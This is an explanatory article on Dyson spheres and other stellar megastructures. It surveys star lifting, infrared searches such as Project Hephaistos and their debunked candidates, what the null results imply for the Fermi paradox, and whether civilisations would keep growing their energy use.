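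Astronomers have begun to check whether any nearby star is moving this way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia DR3 Limits on Stellar Engine Technosignatures in Nearby Stars*, started from 406,984 stars within about 650 light years, measured by the European satellite Gaia. They allowed for unseen companions and instrument errors, which can mimic an engine, and concluded that at most 12 in a million could be accelerating steadily sideways at more than 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ metres per second squared. This rules out very little, because the threshold is 800 million times the acceleration Shkadov's mirror could produce and 2,600 times the most the Star Tug could. A star that kept up such an acceleration would approach the speed of light within 40,000 years.

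### Making a star last

The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in one or two billion years. In 1985 the American physicist David Criswell proposed removing some of its mass, a process called star lifting. A lighter star has less pressure in its core, so it burns its fuel more slowly and shines less brightly.

Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated how much mass to remove from the Sun each year to keep the Earth's sunlight constant. If the builders keep the gas close to the Sun, the Earth's orbit stays the same. If they blow it out of the Solar System, the Sun's gravitational pull weakens and the Earth drifts outwards, so they need to remove less. If they started today, the Sun would burn hydrogen in its core for an extra 10 billion years with the gas kept close, or 6 billion with it blown away. Either way, they would have to remove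 about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, a fiftieth of the mass of Ceres. Lifting that much against the Sun's gravity takes at least 0.03 percent of the Sun's output, or about 3 percent if they heat the surface to do it. A thin partial swarm could supply either amount.

They worked this out from models of ordinary stars of different masses, switching the Sun to lighter models as it lost mass. They acknowledge that this method is flawed because the Sun has already turned much of the hydrogen in its core into helium, and a star that had always been lighter would have used up less by the same age.

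Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulated the Sun itself losing mass, at two and a half times that rate. Its core ran out of hydrogen only 0.4 billion years later than it would have naturally, but by then the lighter Sun was 12 percent dimmer than it is today and the Earth had drifted out to 1.15 AU. The Earth therefore stayed in the habitable zone, where a planet can have liquid water on its surface, until 9.2 billion years from now instead of 1.7 billion. It left only once the Sun had brightened to about 1.5 times its present output. Harry's result for the core is probably the more reliable of the two, because he followed a star with the Sun's own history. In both studies, the Earth gets several billion more years of suitable sunlight.

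Scoggins and Kipping point out that moving the Earth outwards would take about a millionth of the energy, but it would not make the Sun last any longer. They also suggest stripping the Sun down to a red dwarf and feeding the removed gas back over time, which could keep it shining for around 50 trillion years.

Harry's preferred plan does without the Sun. A shade would block its light, and reactors floating in the giant planets would burn their hydrogen and helium to light the Earth by laser. He calculates that the fuel would last 9 million billion years, because the Earth needs only the half a billionth of the Sun's output that reaches it. But if the shade failed when the Sun was a red giant, life on the Earth would die within hours.

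### Dead stars and black holes

A civilisation could also stay after its star had died. *Infrared and Optical Detectability of Dyson Spheres at White Dwarf Stars* (2022) describes hypothetical colonies that remain in orbit around the white dwarf left behind. A sphere at 300 K around a white dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's luminosity would need a thousandth as much material as one at the same temperature around the Sun, but would collect a thousandth of the power.

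Black holes could supply far more energy than the Sun. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (Hsiao, Goto and colleagues, 2021) compares six ways of getting energy from one and finds that the best source of light is the accretion disc, the hot gas that spirals in. Around a black hole of 5 to 20 solar masses, the disc could be up to about 100,000 times as luminous as the Sun. If the black hole did not spin, keeping the disc that bright would take a steady supply of gas, equal to about two-thirds of the mass of Mercury every year.

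## Have astronomers found any, and what does the result show?

Astronomers have found no megastructures, though they have searched for the waste heat of such structures since the 1980s, around millions of stars and in more than a hundred thousand galaxies. They have examined three promising stars with a sharp enough telescope, and each time they found a galaxy far behind the star.

These searches look for Dyson spheres and swarms. A planet-wide city would be much too faint for them to detect, because even at the limit set by its planet's heat balance, it would give off less than a billionth of its star's power.

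### How a partial sphere changes a star's light

A swarm that covers part of a star makes the star dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, modelled a swarm that covers a fraction γ of the star's sky, absorbs all colours equally and turns everything it catches into heat. At any given wavelength, the light from the star and swarm together is

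(1 − γ)S + γH

where S is the light of the bare star at that wavelength and H is the light of a complete sphere that gives off the star's whole output as heat.

A swarm at 300 K that covered a tenth of the sky around a Sun-like star would dim the star's visible light by 10 percent, which is easy to miss because stars differ in brightness anyway. At a wavelength of 12 microns, though, a complete swarm would emit about 590 times as much light as the star, so even this partial one would make the star look about 60 times brighter than it should. At 22 microns it would look about 210 times brighter. The same swarm around a red dwarf at 3,500 K would make it look only about 15 times brighter at 12 microns, because red dwarfs already give off more of their light in the infrared.

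This infrared excess is easy to detect but hard to interpret, because dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat. The equation is the same for a thin cloud of dust that absorbs all colours equally. Young stars have dust left over from their formation, old stars blow off shells of it, and colliding asteroids or planets produce more. A distant galaxy behind a star can also add infrared light, though it does not dim the star. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, concede that brightness measurements alone essentially cannot prove that a Dyson sphere exists.

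### Searches of the Milky Way

The best of the early surveys used IRAS, the satellite that mapped 96 percent of the sky in 1983 and catalogued 250,000 infrared sources. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, looked for sources with the smooth spectrum of a black body at 100 to 600 K. He started with about 11,000 spectra and discarded those with the wrong temperature, the wrong general shape or a well-established natural identity. He compared most of the remaining 1,500 or so with black-body curves. Very few matched, and all of those were ambiguous. His main difficulty was ruling out carbon stars, which are old stars wrapped in sooty dust. Many can be identified by a bright feature at 11.3 microns, but some lack it. The search could have found a complete sphere around a star like the Sun out to about 1,000 light years, a region with about a million such stars.

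Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial spheres instead. It combines distances and visible brightness from the Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from NASA's WISE satellite. In its 2022 paper, the team counted every star whose colours would fit a Dyson sphere, whatever the real cause, to set an upper limit on how common the spheres can be. The table shows the limits for spheres at 300 K.

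| Stars within | Stars in sample | 10 percent covered | 50 percent covered | 90 percent covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 light years | 266,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1,000 light years | 5.2 million | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 3,300 light years | 59 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 16,000 light years | 290 million | 1 in 6 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,200 |

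The limits get weaker with distance, even though the samples grow, because WISE misses more of the faint stars and the samples include more regions where young, dusty stars are forming. The method gives no useful limit at any distance for swarms that cover less than about 1 percent of the star's sky. It also cannot find a complete sphere, because Gaia would not see the star inside.

In the 2024 paper, Suazo and colleagues began with about five million stars within 1,000 light years and kept the 320,000 or so that WISE had detected cleanly at both 12 and 22 microns. They compared each star with 220,745 simulated combinations of a star and a Dyson sphere at 100 to 700 K, and about 11,000 stars matched reasonably well. A neural network trained on WISE images then removed stars in dusty clouds. Further checks removed stars that showed signs of youth or had weak infrared signals, and the team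 inspected the remaining images by eye. That left seven stars, all red dwarfs.

### What happened to the seven candidates

The seven candidate stars were puzzling at first. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars have the masses, sizes and surface gravity of ordinary mature red dwarfs. Those whose spectra the team took showed none of the usual signs of youth. Debris from a recent planetary collision could produce this much infrared light, but astronomers have seen such dusty discs only around heavier stars and around a few red dwarfs that are still drawing in gas.

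Radio astronomers provided the first good explanation. They found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, which is suspicious because few red dwarfs give off steady radio waves. Sharper radio images showed that the source near G is the bright core of a distant galaxy, which appears more than 5 arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). WISE could not separate the two because it blurs together anything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns.

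Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the other candidates' infrared light came from exactly where the stars were, and looked for faint neighbours in older images (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*). The table combines their results with the best-fitting Dyson sphere for each star and with later observations by the James Webb Space Telescope.

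| Candidate | Distance (light years) | Sphere temperature | Share of star covered | Evidence for a background object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 K | 8% | Suggestive: nearby radio source |
| B | 690 | 275 K | 7% | Strong: radio source at the same position |
| C | 720 | 187 K | 14% | Strong: faint neighbour 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | 690 | 178 K | 16% | Conclusive: Webb images and spectrum |
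| E | 900 | 180 K | 8% | Conclusive: Webb images and spectrum |
| F | 860 | 176 K | 17% | None found |
| G | 820 | 100 K | 13% | Conclusive: radio images |

Webb observed D and E in July and September 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026) report that each has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, billions of light years behind it. D's star supplies about 80 percent of the light at 5.6 microns but only 2 percent at 15 microns, and the galaxy supplies the rest. At the star's distance, 1 arcsecond corresponds to more than 200 AU. A sphere at 180 K would have to be within about 1 AU of such a dim star, too close to appear as a separate object. Neither star shows any sign of extra infrared light.

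The team had expected background galaxies to explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated a 1 in 80,000 chance that a suitable galaxy lay within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star, and applied it only to the stars that WISE had detected at long wavelengths, which gave two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applied to all five million stars, the same odds give about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too many, because other steps would have rejected most of these galaxies, but with an estimate that high, finding seven is not surprising.

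Candidate F is therefore the only one of the seven without a known or suspected contaminant. This is weak evidence in its favour, because D and E had also looked uncontaminated in Ren and colleagues' tests. One of three weaker candidates that the project added later also has no known or suspected contaminant. Korn told Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, that sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s may eventually resolve the confusion with background galaxies.

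### Searches of whole galaxies

A civilisation that had spread across its galaxy could put swarms around so many stars that the whole galaxy would glow in the infrared. In 2015 Griffith and colleagues looked for this glow in WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) write in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that the 2015 search could rule out only swarms that caught at least 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight, because it relied on infrared colours and dusty galaxies have similar colours.

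Curtis and colleagues searched only 129 nearby galaxies, but in much more detail. They used measurements at 24 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, and fitted each galaxy with a model of its stars, gas, dust and central black hole, with or without swarms. The model uses a galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light to estimate how much dust it has and how much infrared light that dust should produce. Any infrared light beyond that could be waste heat from swarms.

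To test the method, the researchers added simulated swarms at 300 K to the data, catching between 0 and 50 percent of the starlight. In galaxies that had largely stopped forming stars, the method could detect swarms that caught as little as 4 or 5 percent. Including a swarm in the model did not improve the fit for any of the 129 real galaxies. For a typical galaxy with little star formation, the fits limited any swarm to less than 0.3 percent of the starlight, though the 4 or 5 percent from the test is a safer limit. In a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, even 0.3 percent is the output of about 100 million Suns.

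Another 2026 study, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, covered about 20,000 galaxies and set limits of roughly 2 or 3 percent. Curtis and colleagues object that it divided the typical galaxy's infrared limit by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way instead of measuring each galaxy's own starlight. It also left out galaxies whose colours suggested bursts of star formation or active black holes, which could have removed a real civilisation.

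If a suspicious galaxy turns up, astronomers can check the light from its hot hydrogen gas. Dust reddens this light but a swarm would not, so a galaxy with strong infrared light and little reddening would be worth a closer look.

### Searching for cold swarms

Most of these surveys can detect only structures at roughly 100 to 600 K. Garrett proposed the Slysh halo, a cold swarm of computers far from its star, partly to draw attention to the colder structures they miss. A halo at 12 K shines most strongly at about 240 microns, ten times the longest wavelength WISE measured.

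A cold swarm can still be bright, because it must shed its heat over a larger area. At a wavelength of about 850 microns, a halo at 10 K would be 14 times as bright as one at 30 K with the same power, while stars give off very little light. Garrett calculates that existing telescopes could detect a halo using 7 × 10¹⁹ watts around a star 33 light years away. That is about 3.5 million times humanity's power use, but only two ten-millionths of the Sun's output. Searches for warm swarms can detect only those using tens of thousands of times more power.

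Three surveys have already observed several hundred nearby stars at suitable wavelengths, looking for belts of cold dust. Nobody has yet reanalysed them for haloes, so they set no limit so far. Garrett suggests several ways to tell a halo from dust:

- Dust grains radiate poorly at long wavelengths, so their light fades faster towards the long end of the spectrum than the light of large panels would.
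- A halo's panels should get colder with distance from the star in a predictable way, and they need not scatter visible light as dust does.
- Natural clouds this cold usually contain carbon monoxide, which is easy to detect, and a halo should not.
- A halo would move across the sky with its star, while a background galaxy would stay put.

The last test would have exposed the galaxies behind the Hephaistos stars, given sharp enough images and a few years between them.

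A complete sphere at 10 K around a star like the Sun would be bright enough to appear in the Planck satellite's catalogue out to about 8,000 light years. Garrett thinks one could already be listed there as an unexplained cold source. But a star like the Sun probably has too little solid material around it to build one, and a complete cold sphere around a dim red dwarf would appear in the catalogue only if it were within about 330 light years.

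### What a null result allows

Suppose that a fraction f of stars have swarms, and that a search would certainly notice every one. The chance that none of the N stars in the sample has a swarm is

(1 − f)^N

If a fraction f of stars have Dyson swarms, a search of N stars that could detect every swarm has a probability of about e^(−fN) of finding none. This probability falls to 5 percent when f is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any fraction larger than 3/N. If the search would detect only a share s of the swarms, the limit becomes 3/(sN).

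For 129 galaxies, 3/N is 2.3 percent. Curtis and colleagues give a higher figure, 2.6 percent, for swarms that catch a quarter of a galaxy's light, because their method would have missed some of them.

Suazo and colleagues examined 266,000 stars within 330 light years and found only five that looked as if they had a Dyson sphere 90 percent complete. All five lie in dusty clouds and are probably much farther away than they first seemed. If none has a real sphere, fewer than 1 in 89,000 nearby stars has a sphere this complete with a temperature of 300 K.

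The 2024 search covered five million stars, so if it had been perfect, the limit would be 1 in 1.7 million. It was far from perfect. Some of the seven candidates only just passed its test for a clear infrared signal, so it would have missed similar swarms around dimmer stars. If it would have caught one swarm in ten, which is only a guess, the limit is 1 in 170,000. Because candidate F remains unexplained, it is safer to allow for one real swarm, which changes the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and gives a limit of about 1 in 110,000. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so nearly a million could have swarms without contradicting the survey.

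The formula also assumes that a swarm around one star doesn't change the chance of a swarm around another. This would be false if civilisations spread from star to star, because a galaxy would then tend to have either many swarms or none. Finding no swarms around five million stars near the Sun would then be closer to a single observation of this part of the galaxy.

### The Fermi question

The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later argued that a civilisation that could travel between stars could fill the Milky Way within millions of years, and the Galaxy is more than ten billion years old. If even one had done so, they reasoned, it should be here.

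Swarms strengthen the argument because astronomers could see them from far away. If a civilisation could surround its star within a century or so of building self-replicating factories, as some plans suggest, and if most civilisations wanted that much power, then old civilisations should be easy to see. Astronomers see none, so either at least one of these assumptions is wrong or there are no old civilisations nearby.

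The simplest explanation for the lack of detections is that civilisations are rare. The search results fit this well but cannot confirm it, because they would be the same if civilisations were common and built no megastructures.

Civilisations could also be common over the history of the Galaxy but short-lived. Lacki points out that a visitor to Earth at a random time in its past would almost certainly have found no technology, since radio broadcasting has existed for about a century out of 4.5 billion years. Suppose that one star in a million eventually produces a civilisation, which makes 100,000 of them in the Milky Way over ten billion years. If each kept a swarm for 10,000 years, there would be a one in ten chance of finding even one swarm in the Galaxy at a given moment. Abandoned swarms would not raise that chance much, since most soon grind themselves to dust.

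This reply works only if civilisations stay in their home systems. Once they spread, settlers from one star can replace a society that fails at another, so the Galaxy need never lose all its societies. Lacki wonders whether a civilisation could have filled the Milky Way a billion years ago and then vanished without a trace, but every one of its settlements would have had to fail.

Other replies rest on the limits of the searches. Niven's ringworld would catch about 0.5 percent of the Sun's light, which is 100 billion times as much power as humanity uses but too little for the Hephaistos surveys to set a useful limit. Swarms could be colder than 100 K, as Garrett expects, or hotter than 1,000 K if builders work close to their stars, as Wright thinks they would. The searches also assume that a swarm gives off all the energy it catches as heat. A sphere that beamed most of its energy away, which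 Wright thinks is possible in principle, would have a much weaker infrared signal.

These gaps matter a great deal for single stars but less for galaxies. To escape notice, a civilisation that had filled its galaxy would have to keep nearly all its swarms small, cold or well disguised. Lacki searched for cold galaxies in 2016 and found that none of the roughly three million that Planck could have detected was completely enclosed at a temperature just above that of the background radiation. A civilisation could more plausibly stay hidden by using only red dwarfs, which are the most numerous and longest-lived stars but produce a small share of a galaxy's light. The remaining possibility is that civilisations able to build conspicuous swarms usually choose not to.

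### Humanity's own prospects

Some people read the absence of swarms as a warning. If civilisations often arise and none ever builds a swarm, something may destroy them first, and it may destroy humanity too. The economist Robin Hanson gave the name "Great Filter" to whatever prevents dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads through space. The filter could lie ahead of humanity, in a war or a dangerous technology, or behind it, for example if life almost never begins.

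Astronomers cannot tell from these searches whether civilisations usually destroy themselves or humanity is simply early or alone, because the searches would find nothing in either case. Suppose someone starts by giving a 25 percent chance to each of four possibilities: civilisations almost never arise, they usually destroy themselves, they survive without building anything conspicuous, or they survive and build bright swarms. A perfect search that found nothing would rule out the fourth and raise each of the others to 33 percent.

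The starting guesses matter far more than the searches do. If someone began with an 80 percent chance that civilisations almost never arise and a 5 percent chance each for self-destruction and bright swarms, a perfect search that found no bright swarms would raise the chance of self-destruction only to 5.3 percent. Real searches are far from perfect, so they should change these figures by less.

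## Would a long-lived civilisation want to grow this far?

Nothing in physics obliges anyone to surround a star, so the case that civilisations would do it rests on growth. Dyson assumed steady growth in 1960 and did not defend it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- energy use keeps rising;
- no cheaper way of meeting people's wants appears;
- nothing stops the expansion before it fills the space around the star.

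The argument that any civilisation that lasts long enough ends up with a Dyson swarm assumes, among other things, that its energy use keeps rising and that it does not choose to stop expanding. Records of human energy use offer some evidence on the first assumption, but they cover only about two centuries. We can only guess what people or machines will want thousands of years from now. Physics sets some outer limits to expansion, but the only evidence on whether societies choose to stop sooner comes from human history.

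### How much growth the argument needs

Human power use would have to double about 44 times to go from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the Sun's whole output. At 1 percent a year that would take some 3,000 years. Even an average of 0.003 percent a year would get there in a million years, and the growth need not be steady. At that rate, if power use per person stayed constant, today's population would grow by about 250,000 people a year instead of 70 million. So a civilisation cannot avoid a swarm just by growing slowly; it has to stop growing, or shrink as often as it grows.

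Growth would also have to stop soon after the swarm was finished. As Gurovich (2026) recounts in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Kardashev calculated that at 1 percent growth a year humanity would use as much power as the Sun gives off in 3,200 years and as much as the Galaxy in 5,800. The later date is impossible, because light takes more than 70,000 years to reach the far side of the Galaxy. Even if settlers left the Solar System in every direction at the speed of light and used all the light of every star they passed, demand growing at 1 percent a year would exceed their supply in less than 2,000 years, because the volume they had reached would grow only as the cube of the time. McInnes has called this limit the "light cage".

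A civilisation that lasts millions of years therefore spends nearly all of that time without exponential growth. The prospects for megastructures depend on whether its growth levels off before or after it surrounds its star.

### Has energy use kept rising?

Humanity's energy use grew by an average of 2.6 percent a year from 1850 to 2022, and by about 2 percent a year since 1965, according to Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues (2024) in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*. Extrapolating from a short stretch of the record can go badly wrong. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7 percent growth, at which humanity would be using the Sun's whole output in under 500 years. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, suspect that the expectation of endless exponential growth is itself a product of the boom after 1950.

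Gurovich fitted curves to world energy use from 1965 to 2024, when it rose from 4.95 to 20.16 trillion watts. Exponential growth of 2 percent a year and linear growth of 0.24 trillion watts a year both fit the data very well, and the two fits are statistically indistinguishable. By 2124, the exponential curve reaches about 150 trillion watts and the line only 45 trillion. If linear growth continued, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output after about 10¹⁵ years, or 100,000 times the age of the universe.

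Gurovich concludes that civilisations are unlikely ever to use a whole star's energy, because linear growth in energy use would be too slow to get there in time and waste heat would stop exponential growth first. But the heat limit applies to a planet, not to industry in space. Sixty years of data, which fit both linear and exponential growth, are also poor evidence about the next 3,000 years.

Most of the rise in energy use since 1965 came from population growth. The world's population grew about two and a half times, while energy use per person rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts. By UN estimates, women had about five children each in the mid-1960s and have about 2.2 now, barely more than the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. If fertility settled at 1.5, each generation would be about 70 percent as large as the one before, and ten billion people would fall to about 350 million in 300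 years, though this extrapolation is as crude as Dyson's projection of growth.

Energy use per person has levelled off in some rich countries too. In the United States it peaked in the 1970s and is now about a fifth lower, partly because factories moved abroad. These trends are evidence against steady growth, but they are only a few decades old.

### How much energy people need

Kopparapu and colleagues argue that people will run out of uses for energy long before they need a Dyson swarm. Their main figure comes from a 2022 study by Robert Jackson and others, which found that measures of human well-being stop improving at about 75 gigajoules per person per year. That is 2.4 kilowatts, close to today's world average, though many people get far less. Ten billion people at that level would need solar panels on 3 percent of the Earth's land. Thirty billion would need 8.9 percent and would still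 use only one part in five trillion of the Sun's output.

People may want much more than the 75 gigajoules they need to live long and well. Americans use about four times as much and show little sign of giving it up voluntarily. But even at 10 kilowatts each, roughly the American rate, thirty billion people would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A civilisation would therefore have no reason to surround a star for comfort alone unless its population also became enormous.

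Kopparapu and colleagues doubt that big physics experiments or travel between the stars would need the full power of a star. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes to every reachable galaxy would use that much, but for six hours at most.

### Doing more with less

Civilisations may also meet new wants without using more energy. The British astrophysicist John Barrow proposed ranking them by the smallest things they can manipulate, as Ćirković (2016) explains in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*. Barrow's scale runs from objects the size of their members down through genes, molecules, atoms and elementary particles to the structure of space and time.

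*Qualitative classification of extraterrestrial civilizations* (Ivanov, Beamín and colleagues, 2020) ranks civilisations by how they deal with their surroundings. Animals mostly take the environment as they find it, and people change it with clothes and buildings. A more advanced civilisation would change its own bodies to suit the environment. People who could stand the cold, for example, would not need heating. The most advanced civilisation would merge with its environment. Ivanov and colleagues point out that biological research takes little energy, so a civilisation could advance far in this way without using much more energy.

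The weakness of this argument is that greater efficiency doesn't guarantee lower energy use. People often use the savings to do more, most clearly in computing. Bitcoin miners compete for a set number of new coins by making trial calculations, and the system makes the task harder as computing power increases. By Gurovich's figures, the network went from 7 million trials a second in 2009 to 6.2 × 10²⁰ in 2024. The machines became several hundred thousand times more efficient, yet the network now uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized country. Only the value of the coins limits this use, because miners stop adding machines when electricity costs more than they can earn.

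Other computing could behave in the same way where people compete, as in finance or war, or where more calculation keeps giving better answers. Present chips use about ten thousand times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. If demand for computing doubled every two years, efficiency gains could offset the growth for only about 27 years. After that, computers would need more power or would have to avoid erasing bits.

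Demand for computing is the most likely to keep growing without limit, but nobody knows whether it would. A swarm would also be poorly suited to many computing tasks, because a signal takes 16 minutes to cross a sphere with a radius of 1 AU. Kardashev himself later questioned whether civilisations would spread out. *The Kardashev Scale Doesn't Describe Aliens. It Describes Us* (Ventura, 2026) describes a 1985 paper in which he speculated that they might gather in a few places to make communication easier.

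### Is more power the same as progress?

The growth argument gets some of its appeal from the Kardashev scale, which makes surrounding a star look like the next step for a civilisation. Ventura traces how a tool for radio astronomers became a ranking of civilisations. Sagan also proposed ranking civilisations by stored information, but far fewer people use that scale.

The Kardashev scale gives odd results as a measure of progress. A country that swaps petrol cars for electric ones, which need about a third of the energy, moves down it. Gurovich notes that a civilisation that wastes its power ranks the same as one that uses the same amount well. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the scale's flaws to the outlook of the physicists and astronomers who led the search for aliens, who were used to progress in the form of bigger accelerators and stronger transmitters. *A technological capability scale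 for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) reports that Bradbury also wanted to abandon or greatly change the scale, because the amount of computing a civilisation gets from its energy depends on temperature.

Ćirković defends the Kardashev scale as a guide to what telescopes can find. He describes a rival ranking, by the philosopher Zoltán Galántai, based on how large a disaster a civilisation could survive. Astronomers could hardly measure that from a distance, and surviving larger disasters mostly means spreading out, so the ranking would still depend largely on size. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) calls the Kardashev scale crude but finds no obvious replacement. These are good reasons for astronomers to keep using the scale, but they don't suggest that civilisations will climb it.

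Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis prefer to treat the scale as a limit on the starlight available within a region. They compare it with ten scenarios for humanity in 1,000 years, which Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) built by combining political, economic and technological possibilities and discarding inconsistent combinations. Nine of the scenarios use between a twentieth and about 33 times as much energy as today, though several extend to Neptune or beyond. In the tenth, energy use grows by about 1 percent a year and ends at less than a billionth of the Sun's output. These invented scenarios show that a civilisation could spread widely without using much more energy, but they are not evidence of what will happen. They may also lean towards restraint, because all ten assume that people remain biologically human and that life on Earth survives.

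Other critics object to the outlook behind the plans. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, reject the expectation that civilisations will spread across the Galaxy in an "unbounded colonialist manner". Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote Hart's early reasoning that aliens would have colonised the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". They give the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as an example of the many human societies that never expanded this way. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), an essay in the environmental humanities, values their work for questioning the assumption of endless economic growth.

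This criticism explains where the expectation came from, and a few expanding states are indeed a poor sample of humanity, let alone of other species. But the expectation could still be true, because a way of life can spread whether or not anybody approves of it. The moral comparison with conquest is also weaker for lifeless asteroids, which have no inhabitants.

### Collapse or a turn to stability

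Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that growth might stop early because the Earth's resources are finite and its sunlight is constant, so consumption that grows exponentially must eventually outrun supply. A civilisation then either slows down or collapses. They suggest this explains why nobody has seen any aliens, because the fast-growing civilisations have collapsed and the slow-growing ones have not reached us.

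One of their examples of collapse is Easter Island, but ancient DNA published in 2024 shows no sign of the population crash that scholars used to describe. Slow growth also explains less than they suppose, since growth of even 0.003 percent a year would fill a star system in a million years. Survivors of a collapse can also start again. To explain why we see no other civilisations, the argument has to apply to practically every civilisation, every time.

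Wong and Bartlett propose a more specific mechanism. They build on a 2007 study by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth, patents and crime grow faster than a city's population, roughly as its 1.2th power. If the extra output also feeds population growth, then a population N follows

dN/dt = aN^β − bN

where a and b are constants for the resources that go into new people and into supporting existing ones, and β is about 1.2. Whenever β is more than 1, a large enough population would become infinite in a finite time. No real city can do that, so it faces a crisis unless some innovation resets the equation. The time between resets shrinks as the population grows:

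t ∝ 1 / N^(β−1)

Wong and Bartlett suppose that the internet is turning the whole world into one such city. The civilisation would then need resets more and more often until it missed one and collapsed, unless it saw the danger in time and put stability ahead of growth. They call this change of priorities a "homeostatic awakening".

Under this formula, resets become more frequent only gradually as the population grows. Suppose a civilisation of 8 billion people needs a reset every 30 years. At a trillion people it would need one every 11 or 12 years, which sounds manageable. It would need one every month only at 3.8 × 10²² people, the most the Sun could support at 10 kilowatts each. So the mechanism might stop a civilisation from filling a swarm with people, but it gives little reason to expect collapse on its home planet. Wong and Bartlett suggest that exchanges between artificial agents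 could raise β. If β passed 2, the gaps between crises would add up to a finite time, giving the civilisation a fixed deadline.

Wong and Bartlett say there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis. World population growth seems to be evidence against it, because the rate has more than halved since the 1960s while people have become far more connected. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that what holds for a city need not hold for a civilisation. The lost cities that Wong and Bartlett list, such as Angkor and Babylon, were local failures whose skills and resources passed to their successors. Jackson and Criado-Perez also think that governments can learn to regulate growth, although they admit that many governments ignore research on climate change.

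### One builder in a million

Dyson stopped relying on typical behaviour in his 1966 paper. He proposed instead that if physics allows a project, however big or crazy, one technological society in a million may feel driven to carry it out. Wright quotes this rule in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*. It avoids most arguments about what people need, because it requires only one exception.

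The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and it makes a society of this kind likely only if there are enough societies. If the Galaxy had produced 100,000 societies over its history, the chance that even one was of this kind would be about 10 percent. But a single civilisation that lasted 100 million years would have a 63 percent chance of starting on a swarm if its chance of doing so were one in a million per century.

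Selection could turn a small, fast-growing group into the majority. Suppose one person in a million belongs to a group that grows 1 percent a year faster than everybody else. The group would be half the population after about 1,400 years if its children kept its habits. If 1 percent of members left each year, the advantage would disappear. The Amish, a religious farming people in North America, show that the effect is real, having grown from about 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now. But they use much less energy than their neighbours, so the groups that grow fastest need not be the ones that want to capture a star's energy.

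*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) goes much further and calls the climb up the Kardashev scale "not optional or cultural" but a matter of thermodynamics. It projects that humanity will use the Sun's whole output around 4100 and the whole Galaxy's around 5600, which would mean crossing the Galaxy at some 50 times the speed of light. Life on Earth fits such a law poorly. After billions of years of competition, plants and algae still store less than 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the surface, because a lack of water, nutrients or warmth limits their growth.

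Wright has a more modest picture, in which a swarm forms the way a forest canopy does. Each tree grows towards the light for its own benefit, and eventually the leaves close overhead without anyone having planned it. Settlers who each put up a few collectors could slowly cover their star in the same way. This seems the most believable route to a thin swarm, but it would probably fail before the star was covered, because collectors on uncoordinated orbits collide and destroy each other. A nearly complete swarm needs traffic rules to prevent these collisions.

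### Holding growth down for millions of years

A society that wanted to stay small would constantly have to resist selection for groups that expand, as well as the occasional person eager to build. To keep the risk of a Dyson swarm below 10 percent over a million years, it would have to hold the chance of starting one below about one in 100,000 per century. No large human institution has lasted much more than 2,000 years.

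Wong and Bartlett give three examples of restraint: the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. These agreements are only decades old, and each covers one narrow activity. Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially. Birth rates, by contrast, have fallen in many countries without any agreement to limit the world's population. This kind of restraint takes little effort because people want it, but selection gradually weakens it by favouring those who have more children.

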